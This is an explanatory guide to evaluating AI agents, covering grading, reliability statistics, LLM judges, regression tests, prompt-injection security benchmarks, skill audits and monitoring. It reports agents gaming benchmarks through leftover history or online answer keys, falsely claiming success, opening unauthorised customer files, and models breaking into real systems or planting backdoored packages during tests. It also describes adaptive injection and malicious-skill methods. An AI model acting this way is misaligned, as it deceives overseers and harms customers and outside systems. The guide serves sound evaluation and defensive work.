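Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the basic terms. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and criteria for success, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of a trial, and one task can have several graders. A suite is a collection of tasks with a common aim, such as testing refunds, cancellations and escalations.

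A refund task needs a customer's message, an order database, the shop's policy, the contents of memory, and a statement of what should be true at the end. Software should restore all of this before every trial. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history that earlier trials left. An agent with memory can gain a similar advantage whenever the reset doesn't include its memory.

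Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a trial. It also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. If a strong model fails a task in 100 out of 100 trials, the task is probably broken.

The test should run the whole system, because the software around the model affects the result as much as the model does. In a multi-agent system, that includes the handoffs between agents, since agents that each pass their own tests can still fail when they work together.

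### Grading the outcome and grading the path

An outcome grader checks the state of the world after the trial, such as whether the database contains a refund of the right amount. A path grader checks how the agent got there. Suppose an agent can't find the price of a returned coat, so it looks up the same coat's price in another customer's file and refunds the correct 240 euros. The trial passes the outcome grader but should fail the path grader, because the agent had no right to open that file.

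You can tell which kind a grader is from whether comparing the databases before and after the trial would be enough to reach its verdict. That comparison would show an unwanted change to another customer's record, but not whether the agent had read the record.

Good outcome graders therefore look for unwanted changes as well as the wanted one. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a set of 507 business tasks in which a trial passes only if every check *c* on the final state, the side effects and, for some tasks, the closing message succeeds:

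$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_m, \qquad c_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

When a task's score is the product of its checks, one failed check makes the score zero. But a grader tests only the conditions someone thought to write down. Anthropic's sample refund task requires a resolved ticket, a processed refund of no more than 100, an identity check and a confirmation. A refund paid into a fraudster's account could meet all the conditions other than the amount limit, because the customer asking for it was genuine. The task needs another check that compares the payout account with one the customer has confirmed.

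Anthropic generally prefers grading outcomes to requiring a specific sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid solutions that the designers didn't foresee. Outcome graders can still penalize such solutions. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

Path grading is useful because agents break the rules in many runs that count as successes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) regraded customer-service runs and withheld credit when the agent had violated procedure. On retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%. A language model did much of the regrading, but human reviewers checked all 131 successes it had rejected and confirmed 92% to 95% of its findings.

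Both positions are compatible with path graders that forbid certain actions without prescribing a sequence of steps. The refund agent may look up the order and the return in either order, but it may never pay before the return is confirmed or open an unrelated customer's file. A sensible limit is to include only rules the company would enforce against a human employee.

### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

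Two measures summarize repeated trials. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* trials, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. For a task on which each independent trial succeeds with probability *p*,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, its pass@8 (the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds) is above 99.99%, while its pass^8 (the chance that all eight succeed) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Pass@k suits a coding agent that can try several solutions and keep the one that passes the tests. Pass^k is the better measure for a refund service, which can't undo a wrong payment by trying again.

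The average success rate alone doesn't determine pass^k. Suppose the system always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. The average is still 90%, but

$$\text{pass}^8 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1^8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^8) = 0.58$$

A series of eight runs fails if any run fails, so further failures in the same series make no difference. Failures concentrated in certain tasks therefore cause fewer series to fail than the same number of failures spread evenly. A task that succeeds 90% of the time passes all eight runs 43% of the time. Raising its success rate to 100% adds 57 points to that figure, while lowering it to 80% subtracts 26. Concentrated failures are also easier to manage, because the team can send those kinds of request to a person.

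Li and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times with each of 18 models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of trials. Its pass^20, the share of tasks it completed in all 20 trials, was 47.5%, and it succeeded about 36% of the time on the remaining tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

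Estimating pass^k takes at least *k* trials per task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the unbiased estimate for a task with *c* successes in *n* trials, which a team then averages over all tasks:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of *k* trials that contain no failure. With nine successes in ten trials, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight leave out the failed trial, so the estimate is 20%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the eighth power would give 43%, but this method overstates pass^k on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the corresponding estimate for pass@k.

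Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a corrected part of τ-bench and the general assistant benchmark GAIA to test 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools well, but many gave different results when the same instruction was reworded. The study used only one agent design per benchmark, so other designs might do better.

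Their measure of consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is a task's success rate, averaged over tasks. It is zero for a task that succeeds half the time and one for a task that always succeeds or always fails, so teams should read it alongside the success rate. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, includes examples of consistent failure. In one category of decision, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right on all three attempts, and the failures tended to recur, so retrying such tasks helps little.

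### Language models as graders

Teams often use another language model, known as a judge, to assess what ordinary code can't easily check, such as whether an agent explained a refusal accurately. They give the judge the transcript and a scoring guide. Ordinary code can handle checks such as verifying an account number or comparing two databases.

Judges have several documented biases. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) lists a tendency to favour answers based on their position, their length, or whether they came from the same model as the judge. *BabelJudge* (2026) adds problems specific to agents. Judges may score a longer run higher even if the extra steps add nothing, and may miss calls to tools that don't exist or calls with wrong arguments, such as a fraudster's account number in a refund.

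A judge can also be consistent without being right. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the scoring built into τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, only 56.2% of the time. Running the same judge twice and comparing the results is therefore no test of its accuracy. (The built-in scoring may contain errors too, so the gap isn't all the judge's fault.)

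Confident wording from the agent makes its work harder to judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could distinguish real successes from runs in which the agent had failed but reported success. A judge's score was the probability that it would rate a random real success above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On τ²-bench, no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges rated agents that admitted failure as worse than agents that wrongly claimed success. The judges included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer ones may do better. A team can avoid much of the problem by checking the payment record with code.

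Giving the judge tools to check the facts doesn't remove bias either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been moved correctly. After reading a false note from a supposed expert, the judge still failed the run, and the run's score dropped from 0.99 to 0.70. Teams should keep earlier verdicts, including alerts from monitors, out of the judge's prompt.

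Judges do much better on narrow questions. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of agents that respond to computer break-ins, judges scored separate checkpoints against a detailed guide. A security expert graded a sample without seeing the judges' scores. Their agreement was 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. There was only one expert, but the result supports Anthropic's advice to grade each aspect separately and let the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence.

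### Correcting the judge's score

A judge's overall agreement with people can hide the errors that matter. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle transactions, argues that teams should measure how often a judge misses errors and use that rate to correct the reported quality. This requires a calibration set, a sample of runs that both people and the judge have graded. Teams use it to estimate the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct runs it passes) and specificity (the share of incorrect runs it fails).

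Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose the judge passes 60% of refunds, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. Then

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.65} = 0.46$$

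Only about 46% of the refunds were correct. Out of 1,000 runs, the judge passed 600, including about 438 of the 462 correct ones and 162 of the 538 incorrect ones. With these error rates, the judge overstates a system's success rate when the true rate is below 86% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

If the team graded 1,000 runs with the judge and calibrated it on 100 correct and 100 incorrect runs, the corrected figure would have a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way. The raw 60% would have a margin of only three points, but it would be biased. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected figure comes from estimating the judge's specificity, so extra human labels are more useful on incorrect runs. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small batch of labels and using it to decide how to divide the rest between correct and incorrect runs.

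Comparing two versions of an agent is riskier. Suppose a new version still succeeds on 46% of runs but writes more persuasive reports when it fails, so the judge's specificity drops to 50%. The judge now passes 71% of its runs. If the team reuses the old calibration, the "corrected" rate is 63%, an apparent gain of 17 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which shared calibration reversed the ranking of two models. Teams should label runs from both versions. Fiedler also warns that when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and the result becomes unstable. Teams should improve such a judge before relying on its corrected scores.

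### Tests before release and evaluation in live use

Tests before release have known answers and can't harm a customer, but they cover only the situations the team has imagined. Live traffic includes the situations the team missed, but the correct answers usually aren't known.

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite before release | Success on known tasks | Real requests may differ |
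| Graded sample of live runs | Quality across actual traffic | The correct answer may be unknown |
| Limited rollout | Problems with a new version, among a few users | Rare failures may not occur |
| Random comparison of versions | The effect of a change on results | It needs many runs |

A live grader would probably pass the fraudulent refund on Friday, and the mistake would become clear a week later, when the customer complains. When a complaint, reversed payment or reopened case comes in, teams should therefore link it to the original trace and correct the grade.

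To estimate overall quality, a team has to grade a random sample of runs or correct for how it chose them. Suppose a service handles 10,000 runs and software flags 200 of them. People grade all the flagged runs and find 60 failures. They also grade 196 of the 9,800 unflagged runs, one in 50, and find two failures. Each of those two represents an estimated 50 failures among the unflagged runs, so the estimated total is 60 + 100 = 160 failures, or 1.6% of all runs. Dividing the 62 observed failures by the 396 graded runs would give a misleading 16%. Finding rare misconduct requires monitoring far more of the traffic.

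A limited rollout gives the new version to a small share of customers, with an easy way to switch back. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to production, with stricter levels for agents that act without human review. A 90% success rate may be acceptable for an assistant whose work a person checks but unacceptable for an agent that pays out money without review.

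Small rollouts can miss serious problems. If the old version fails in 1% of runs and the new one in 2%, a randomized comparison needs about 2,300 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Shared memory complicates the comparison because a false entry written by the new version can cause the old one to fail. Assigning each customer to one version for the whole trial and keeping customers' memories separate prevents most of this interference.

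Before release, teams can learn more from fewer trials by running both versions of an agent on the same tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares the number of successes on each task with a paired statistical test, which also detects partial improvements, such as a rise from one success in three trials to two in three.

An agent's results can change without a new release. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some suppliers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. Customers' requests and the tools that agents use also change. This gradual change, called drift, is one reason to evaluate agents across many sessions over time, as AGNTCY's *Observability and Evaluation* recommends.

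Running a fixed test suite against the live configuration every day helps explain changes in the live score. If the suite's score falls, something in the system has probably changed. If only the live score falls, the requests are more likely to have changed. The judge can also drift, so the team should regularly have it regrade an unchanged set of human-labeled transcripts.

### Turning failures into regression tests

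A regression suite checks that the system still handles tasks it used to handle, and Anthropic expects the system to pass nearly every time. Tasks the agent can't yet do reliably belong in a separate suite until it can. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start.

To turn the refund fraud into a regression test, the team would:

1. Restore the orders, policy and memory as they were before Monday's email, with invented names and account numbers.
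2. Run both sessions, so that the system has the chance to store the false account and use it later.
3. Fail any trial that pays into an account the customer hasn't confirmed.
4. Confirm that the old version fails the test and the repaired version passes.
5. Add a matching task in which a real customer changes banks, confirms the new account and should get the money.

Without the last task, a system that refused every change of account would score perfectly. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search and needed both questions that called for a search and questions that didn't. The team should also vary the email's wording, but an attacker who adapts to the defence requires a separate kind of security test.

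An unrepaired system can pass a trial by chance, so one success doesn't show that the repair worked. If the original failure occurred in one run out of 20, the team needs about 60 successes in a row to make chance an unlikely explanation, as in the test for restrictions lost during compaction.

Chance also produces false alarms. If a suite has 50 tasks and each succeeds 99% of the time, at least one will fail in about 40% of test rounds even when nothing has got worse. Teams often rerun a failed task until it passes, but that measures pass@k, while customers depend on pass^k. A better method is to set the number of trials in advance and compare each task's success rate with its past rate. A single forbidden action, such as paying an unconfirmed account, should be enough to stop the release.

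### Reading transcripts to check the scores

A score can be wrong even when every grader works as designed. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search the logs from several of the benchmarks. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. Others had used the wrong credit card to book flights, which scored the same as giving no answer. The official τ-bench software also included an agent whose prompt contained examples from the test. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs and had to discard the results.

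Shortcuts may be common even where nobody has seen an agent use them. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined 36 tasks from the AutoLab benchmark and found that 24 exposed something an agent could exploit to raise its score. Often the files that determined the score were in the agent's own workspace.

Broken tasks can make agents look worse than they are. Kirgis and colleagues read τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and found errors in 25, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score was bound to rise because they had started their search with tasks that almost every agent failed. But they checked each task by hand, and an earlier independent review had found errors in 24 of the 50.

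A faulty grader can lower an agent's score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. According to Anthropic, one grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After corrections to the grading and tasks, and a switch to less restrictive software around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

Transcripts can also reveal differences between agents with the same score. Kirgis and colleagues looked at tasks in which a simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often, which would matter to a company choosing between them to handle refunds.

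One objection is that nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, and that having a language model read them brings back the problems of using models as judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding a specific behavior in a finished transcript is much easier than doing the task. Tests of language models as transcript readers have given mixed results. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for four kinds of flaw and compared them with human reviewers. Individual scanners caught 17% to 93% of the flawed transcripts, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, and correctly cleared 84% to 97% of the sound ones. The scanners also found real problems, such as CORE-Bench tasks whose answers were readable in the supplied code.

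The number of transcripts to read depends on how good the reader is. If a share *v* of transcripts contains a flaw and the reader notices a share *s* of those, the chance of finding nothing in *n* random transcripts is

$$(1 - vs)^n$$

Mohl and colleagues calculate that a person who notices 80% of flaws must read about 75 transcripts without finding a given flaw to be about 95% confident that the flaw occurs in fewer than 5% of transcripts. A scanner that detects half of flaws needs about 120 transcripts, and one that detects only 17% would need about 350. People should then check the transcripts the scanner flags, because many of the flags will be false. The sample should include passed trials as well as failed ones, because a trial in which the agent read another customer's file before completing a refund will be among the passes.

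## Security testing: measuring resistance to attack

A regression test for the refund fraud repeats one email, but a fraudster whose email fails can write another. Security testing therefore has to measure how the system holds up against the worst input an attacker can find, because an attacker who finds one wording that works will keep using it. A system can resist most attacks and still fail against the worst one. In a month-long public contest described in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, participants made more than two million attempts to get agents to break their policies. About 60,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%, and these included successful attacks on every agent in the contest.

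### Attack success and usefulness

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, defined three rates that a team should report together:

- Usefulness without attack is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes correctly when nobody interferes.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
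- Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Suppose the refund service handles 180 of 200 ordinary requests correctly. The team then repeats all 200 with a hostile email in each customer's history. The service handles 150 correctly, pays the attacker in 10 and fails in some other way in 40. Its usefulness drops from 90% to 75%, and the attack success rate is 5%. The 40 other failures matter because an attacker who can't steal money may still block customers' refunds. A service that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the two usefulness figures.

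### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo set the pattern for these tests in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools that read or change their data. A user task might be to pay a bill saved in a file, and an injection task might be to send money to the attacker's account. The simulated data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. For each test, software fills a placeholder with the attacker's text, runs the agent and inspects the data afterwards. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives

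$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

security cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

Ordinary code decides whether the attack worked. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided language-model judges because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. The choice of grader can change the result considerably. In *INFUSE* (2026), a newer benchmark covering 19 models, a language-model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while fixed rules counted 15.4%. (Some of those models are as old as Claude 3 Haiku, so neither average describes current ones.)

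The 2024 results are out of date, but they still show two ways a score can mislead. First, an average can hide a wide spread. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, but never succeeded on one travel task that required two unrelated malicious actions. Second, a weak model can look safe because it can't do what the attacker asks. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check whether the agent can achieve it.

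One simple defence had the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but it can't help when the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the cases. A refund agent has this problem because it needs the payment tool to do its job.

A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks and includes helpful outside instructions, according to *StepGuard* (2026). These test whether an agent ignores all outside instructions. In a real shop, such an agent would ignore a courier's notice that a return needs a new label.

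### What a clean result proves

Suppose the refund service stops all 300 attacks in a test. As with the sixty trials of a restriction after compaction, the 95% upper bound is the success rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so that (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The true rate could therefore still be about 1%. For other numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a close estimate of how high the rate could be.

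A rate of 1% per attempt sounds low, but an attacker needs only one success, so the measure that matters is pass@k. For 100 independent attempts it is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Even if all 300 attacks in a test fail, an attacker could still have a 63% chance of getting through within 100 tries. To lower that estimate to 5%, the team would need about 5,800 trials with no successful attack.

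Both calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. Adaptive attackers violate these assumptions by studying the agent's responses and revising the text. They can also use kinds of attack that the test didn't include, and the 1% bound doesn't apply to those.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that read web pages, shows how wrong the assumption can be. Attackers had up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, starting with a fixed text and revising it until the attack worked. The third column below shows the result of applying the independence formula to the first-attempt rates.

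| Target | First attempt | Predicted for 64 independent attempts | Actual, with up to 64 adapted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |

For GPT-5.5, the formula greatly underestimates the risk because attackers improved their attacks by revising them. For Sonnet 5, it overestimates the risk, probably because the model was vulnerable mainly on certain tasks and further attempts on the others achieved little. A team therefore has to run all 64 attempts to learn the risk after 64 attempts. GPT-5.5 also looked about four times safer than Sonnet 5 on the fixed texts but was twice as vulnerable once attackers adapted.

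Attack success also depends on the attacker's goal. Sonnet 5 gave a manipulated answer in 41% of the tasks where the attacker sought one, and made a forbidden change to an application in 8% of the tasks where the attacker sought that instead. For GPT-5.5 the rates were 81% and 29%. A refund service should measure the two kinds of attack separately, since a false answer may mislead the employee who approves payments even when the agent won't send the money itself.

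### Adaptive attacks on published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. The attacker proposed several texts, observed how the system responded, and revised the most promising ones. Depending on the defence, the attacks came from a search program, a model trained by trial and error, a method that used the target model's internal calculations, or participants in an online contest of more than 500 people.

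Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them change the prompt. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

These attackers had large computing resources because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. A company might reasonably care about the effort too, because if an attack takes thousands of attempts, someone has time to notice it, and many criminals will choose an easier target. This is a good reason to report attack success at several levels of effort, and *AutoPI* (2026) recommends stating the number of attempts behind every figure.

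Developers have responded by making the models themselves more resistant. GPT-Red, for example, uses an attacking model to train the defending one. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks reused from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

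Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built a stronger attacker. It consists of eight pairs of agents that share notes and copy one another's best attempts, with at most 320 attempts per scenario. Each of the 100 scenarios gives the target model an ordinary task and tools from an unrelated field. The attack succeeds if the model makes a particular call to an unrelated tool, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. The goals are harmless so that the test measures whether the model follows outside instructions, not whether it recognises a crime.

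When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attacking agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts, so testing with only this weaker attacker would have produced a perfect score. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it broke 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and 21 of the other 87 in the remaining 170, for a total of 34. The attacks therefore seem to have improved as they went on. Three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in only one scenario out of 100.

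The test was harsher than most real attacks in some respects. Google turned off the protections outside the model, and the attackers could see how the model responded to each attempt, which the sender of an email usually can't. But a criminal can practise on a personal account and use the result elsewhere. In BrowseSafe++, attackers broke 28% of the tasks on all seven models tested, and in the public contest, 15% to 50% of successful attacks also worked on another model. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone. Some newer designs restrict what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text, which can stop an attack even if it fools the model.

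### Developers' results for recent models

The figures below come from Kurakin and colleagues, from Anthropic, and from VentureBeat's report on the documentation Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. "Safeguards" means protections outside the model, such as a classifier that looks for injected text.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
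| Gemini 4 Argon, simulated tools | 150 per scenario, adaptive | Off | 13% of scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon, simulated tools | Up to 320 per scenario, adaptive | Off | 34% of scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web browser | 100 per environment, adaptive | Off | 8.0% of attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web browser | 100 per environment, adaptive | Improved version on | 1.4% of attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
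| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 200 | Off | 0% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the Gemini figures give the share of scenarios that an attacker eventually broke, while the Opus 4.5 figures give the share of individual attacks that worked. If the 1.4% success rate were the same in every environment and each attack were independent, an attacker would break about three quarters of environments within 100 attempts. The Opus 4.6 figures show that a model can be safe in one setting and highly vulnerable in another, so a team should look for results from a setting like its own.

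Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0%. Zero successes in 129 scenarios still leaves an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate, even if attackers use only the same kinds of scenario. Fifteen attempts is also far fewer than the 320 that broke a third of the Gemini scenarios. Anthropic has since released newer models, including the two in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and a team that switches models needs new results.

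A safeguard's effect is hard to measure when other test conditions change at the same time. Kurakin and colleagues broke 99 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its safeguards off, but only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios with them on. But in the second test, the attacking model was weaker, it had only 25 attempts, and its goals were openly malicious. To measure a safeguard's effect, a team should run the same attacker with the same limit on attempts, once with the safeguard and once without. It should then test again, letting the attacker adapt to the safeguard.

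### Auditing skills before installation

An agent's own tests don't cover components that the company installs later. Many agents can load skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and files for a particular job. A malicious skill can look harmless until it runs in the right conditions. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a file organiser with a rule that sends certain files away "for review". This looks like ordinary file management to a scanner, and the danger appears only on a computer where one of those files contains passwords.

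Their method, published in June 2026, runs the skill and watches what happens:

1. A language model reads the skill and lists the tools and data it could affect, such as files, memory or web access.
2. It writes realistic requests that would exercise those parts of the skill.
3. Software prepares an isolated environment with whatever the skill might look for, including fake passwords and imitations of missing applications.
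4. An agent carries out the requests with only that skill enabled, while the system records its tool calls, file access and network requests.
5. A model judges the trace as harmless, harmful and executed, harmful but blocked, or uncertain.

If the test agent refuses to follow a malicious instruction, the audit still labels the skill harmful, since another agent might not refuse. When a run crashes before it reaches the suspicious part, the system tries to repair the setup and repeat the run, because a missing file could otherwise make a dangerous skill look safe.

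Lan and Xiao tested the method on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills for OpenClaw. It caught 88% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones, for an accuracy of 90%. The best scanner that only read the files caught 70% and wrongly flagged 12%. Lan and Xiao report its accuracy as 77%, though those rates imply 79%. A version of the scanner that used a language model caught 98% but wrongly flagged 90% of the harmless skills.

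Half the skills in this test were malicious, a much higher share than normal. If only one skill in 100 were malicious, about nine out of ten warnings from the new method would be false, so people would have to check the traces before rejecting a skill.

In a second experiment, an attacker repeatedly rewrote 20 malicious skills, keeping whichever version looked least suspicious to the file scanners. Two scanners went from catching all 20 to catching none within two rounds, while Runtime Skill Audit still caught 19 or 20. But the attacker was trying to evade the scanners, not the audit. A more determined attacker could make a skill wait for a particular date, or stay inactive when it finds signs of a test environment. Lan and Xiao acknowledge that their method can't rule out behavior that its requests never trigger.

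An audit also covers only the version the team tested. Any of the fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp would rightly have passed. Teams should therefore install exactly the version they audited and repeat the audit before each update.

### Whether tests resemble deployment

Hossain and colleagues rated the papers in their review on four aspects of quality, and relevance to the real world scored lowest, at 2.9 out of 5. Only 3.5% of the papers dealt with the security of code execution. Developers' tests have gaps too. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company acknowledged that its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

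Each condition makes the other more dangerous. A model that persists at a task with no permitted solution has to go outside the scope, and if some signs suggest a simulation, it can conclude that doing so will hurt nobody.

Anthropic has since built a test that combines the two in a simulated internet. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a backdoored package or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and the difference between these two rates could easily be due to chance.

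Anthropic questions how realistic these rates are. Another AI system ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in normal use. In every harmful run, the model had also reasoned, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. The models may have recognised a test, or they may convince themselves they are in one when a task is impossible. Recognising a test can distort the results in either direction, because a model may be reckless when nothing seems at stake or careful when it expects someone to be watching.

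A company testing its own agent has an advantage over a model developer because it knows what its live traffic looks like. Customers named "Test User", round amounts and empty order histories all reveal to the agent that it is being tested. The company can check for such signs by mixing test transcripts with real ones, removing personal data, and asking a language model to identify which are which. If the model can easily tell them apart, the agent probably can too.

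### Keeping the test itself safe

A realistic security test gives an agent a reason to do harm, so the team has to make sure that any harm stays inside the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, sets out practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards:

- Run the test in a hardened, isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and keep the access keys for that connection outside it. Verify this before every evaluation.
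- Ask the model to look for ways out of the environment first, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second isolated environment.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that can't reach their target often look for another route.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope and which are not.
- Have a monitor that knows the scope watch the run, end it if the model goes outside, and alert a person.

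Anthropic recommends stating limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a setup mistake makes the claim false, the model may decide that the internet it has found must be part of the simulation. The instruction applies whether or not the model has access.

These practices don't formally apply to a shop testing its refund agent, but the same precautions make sense. The test should use a fake payment service, made-up customers and an email server that can't deliver outside the company. A copy of the live system with its real payment credentials is unsafe for testing, even if every customer in it is fictional.

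An deliberately impossible task, like Anthropic's new test, is a useful way to check whether an agent stops, provided every outside system is an imitation. The advice to use solvable tasks still applies, because a task that is impossible by accident is dangerous where the agent can reach real outside systems. The shop could ask its agent for a refund that no policy allows, leave an unlocked administrator account within reach, and pass the agent only if it declines or refers the request to a person.

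## Detection: finding attacks and misconduct in live activity

An agent that ignores an unlocked administrator account in a test may still use one in production, so teams have to monitor agents there too. A monitor can check an action before it takes effect, raise an alert while the run continues, or review the run after it has ended.

Only a guardrail, which checks the tool call before it runs, can prevent the action. In the refund fraud, it would have stopped the 240-euro payment. An alert to an employee during the run would have come too late, because the payments agent called the payment tool about a second and a half after it read the account number. In a coding task that lasts for hours, a person often has time to step in. Review afterwards can't recover money already sent, but it can stop the next payment to the same account. The reviewer can also use later evidence, such as a complaint.

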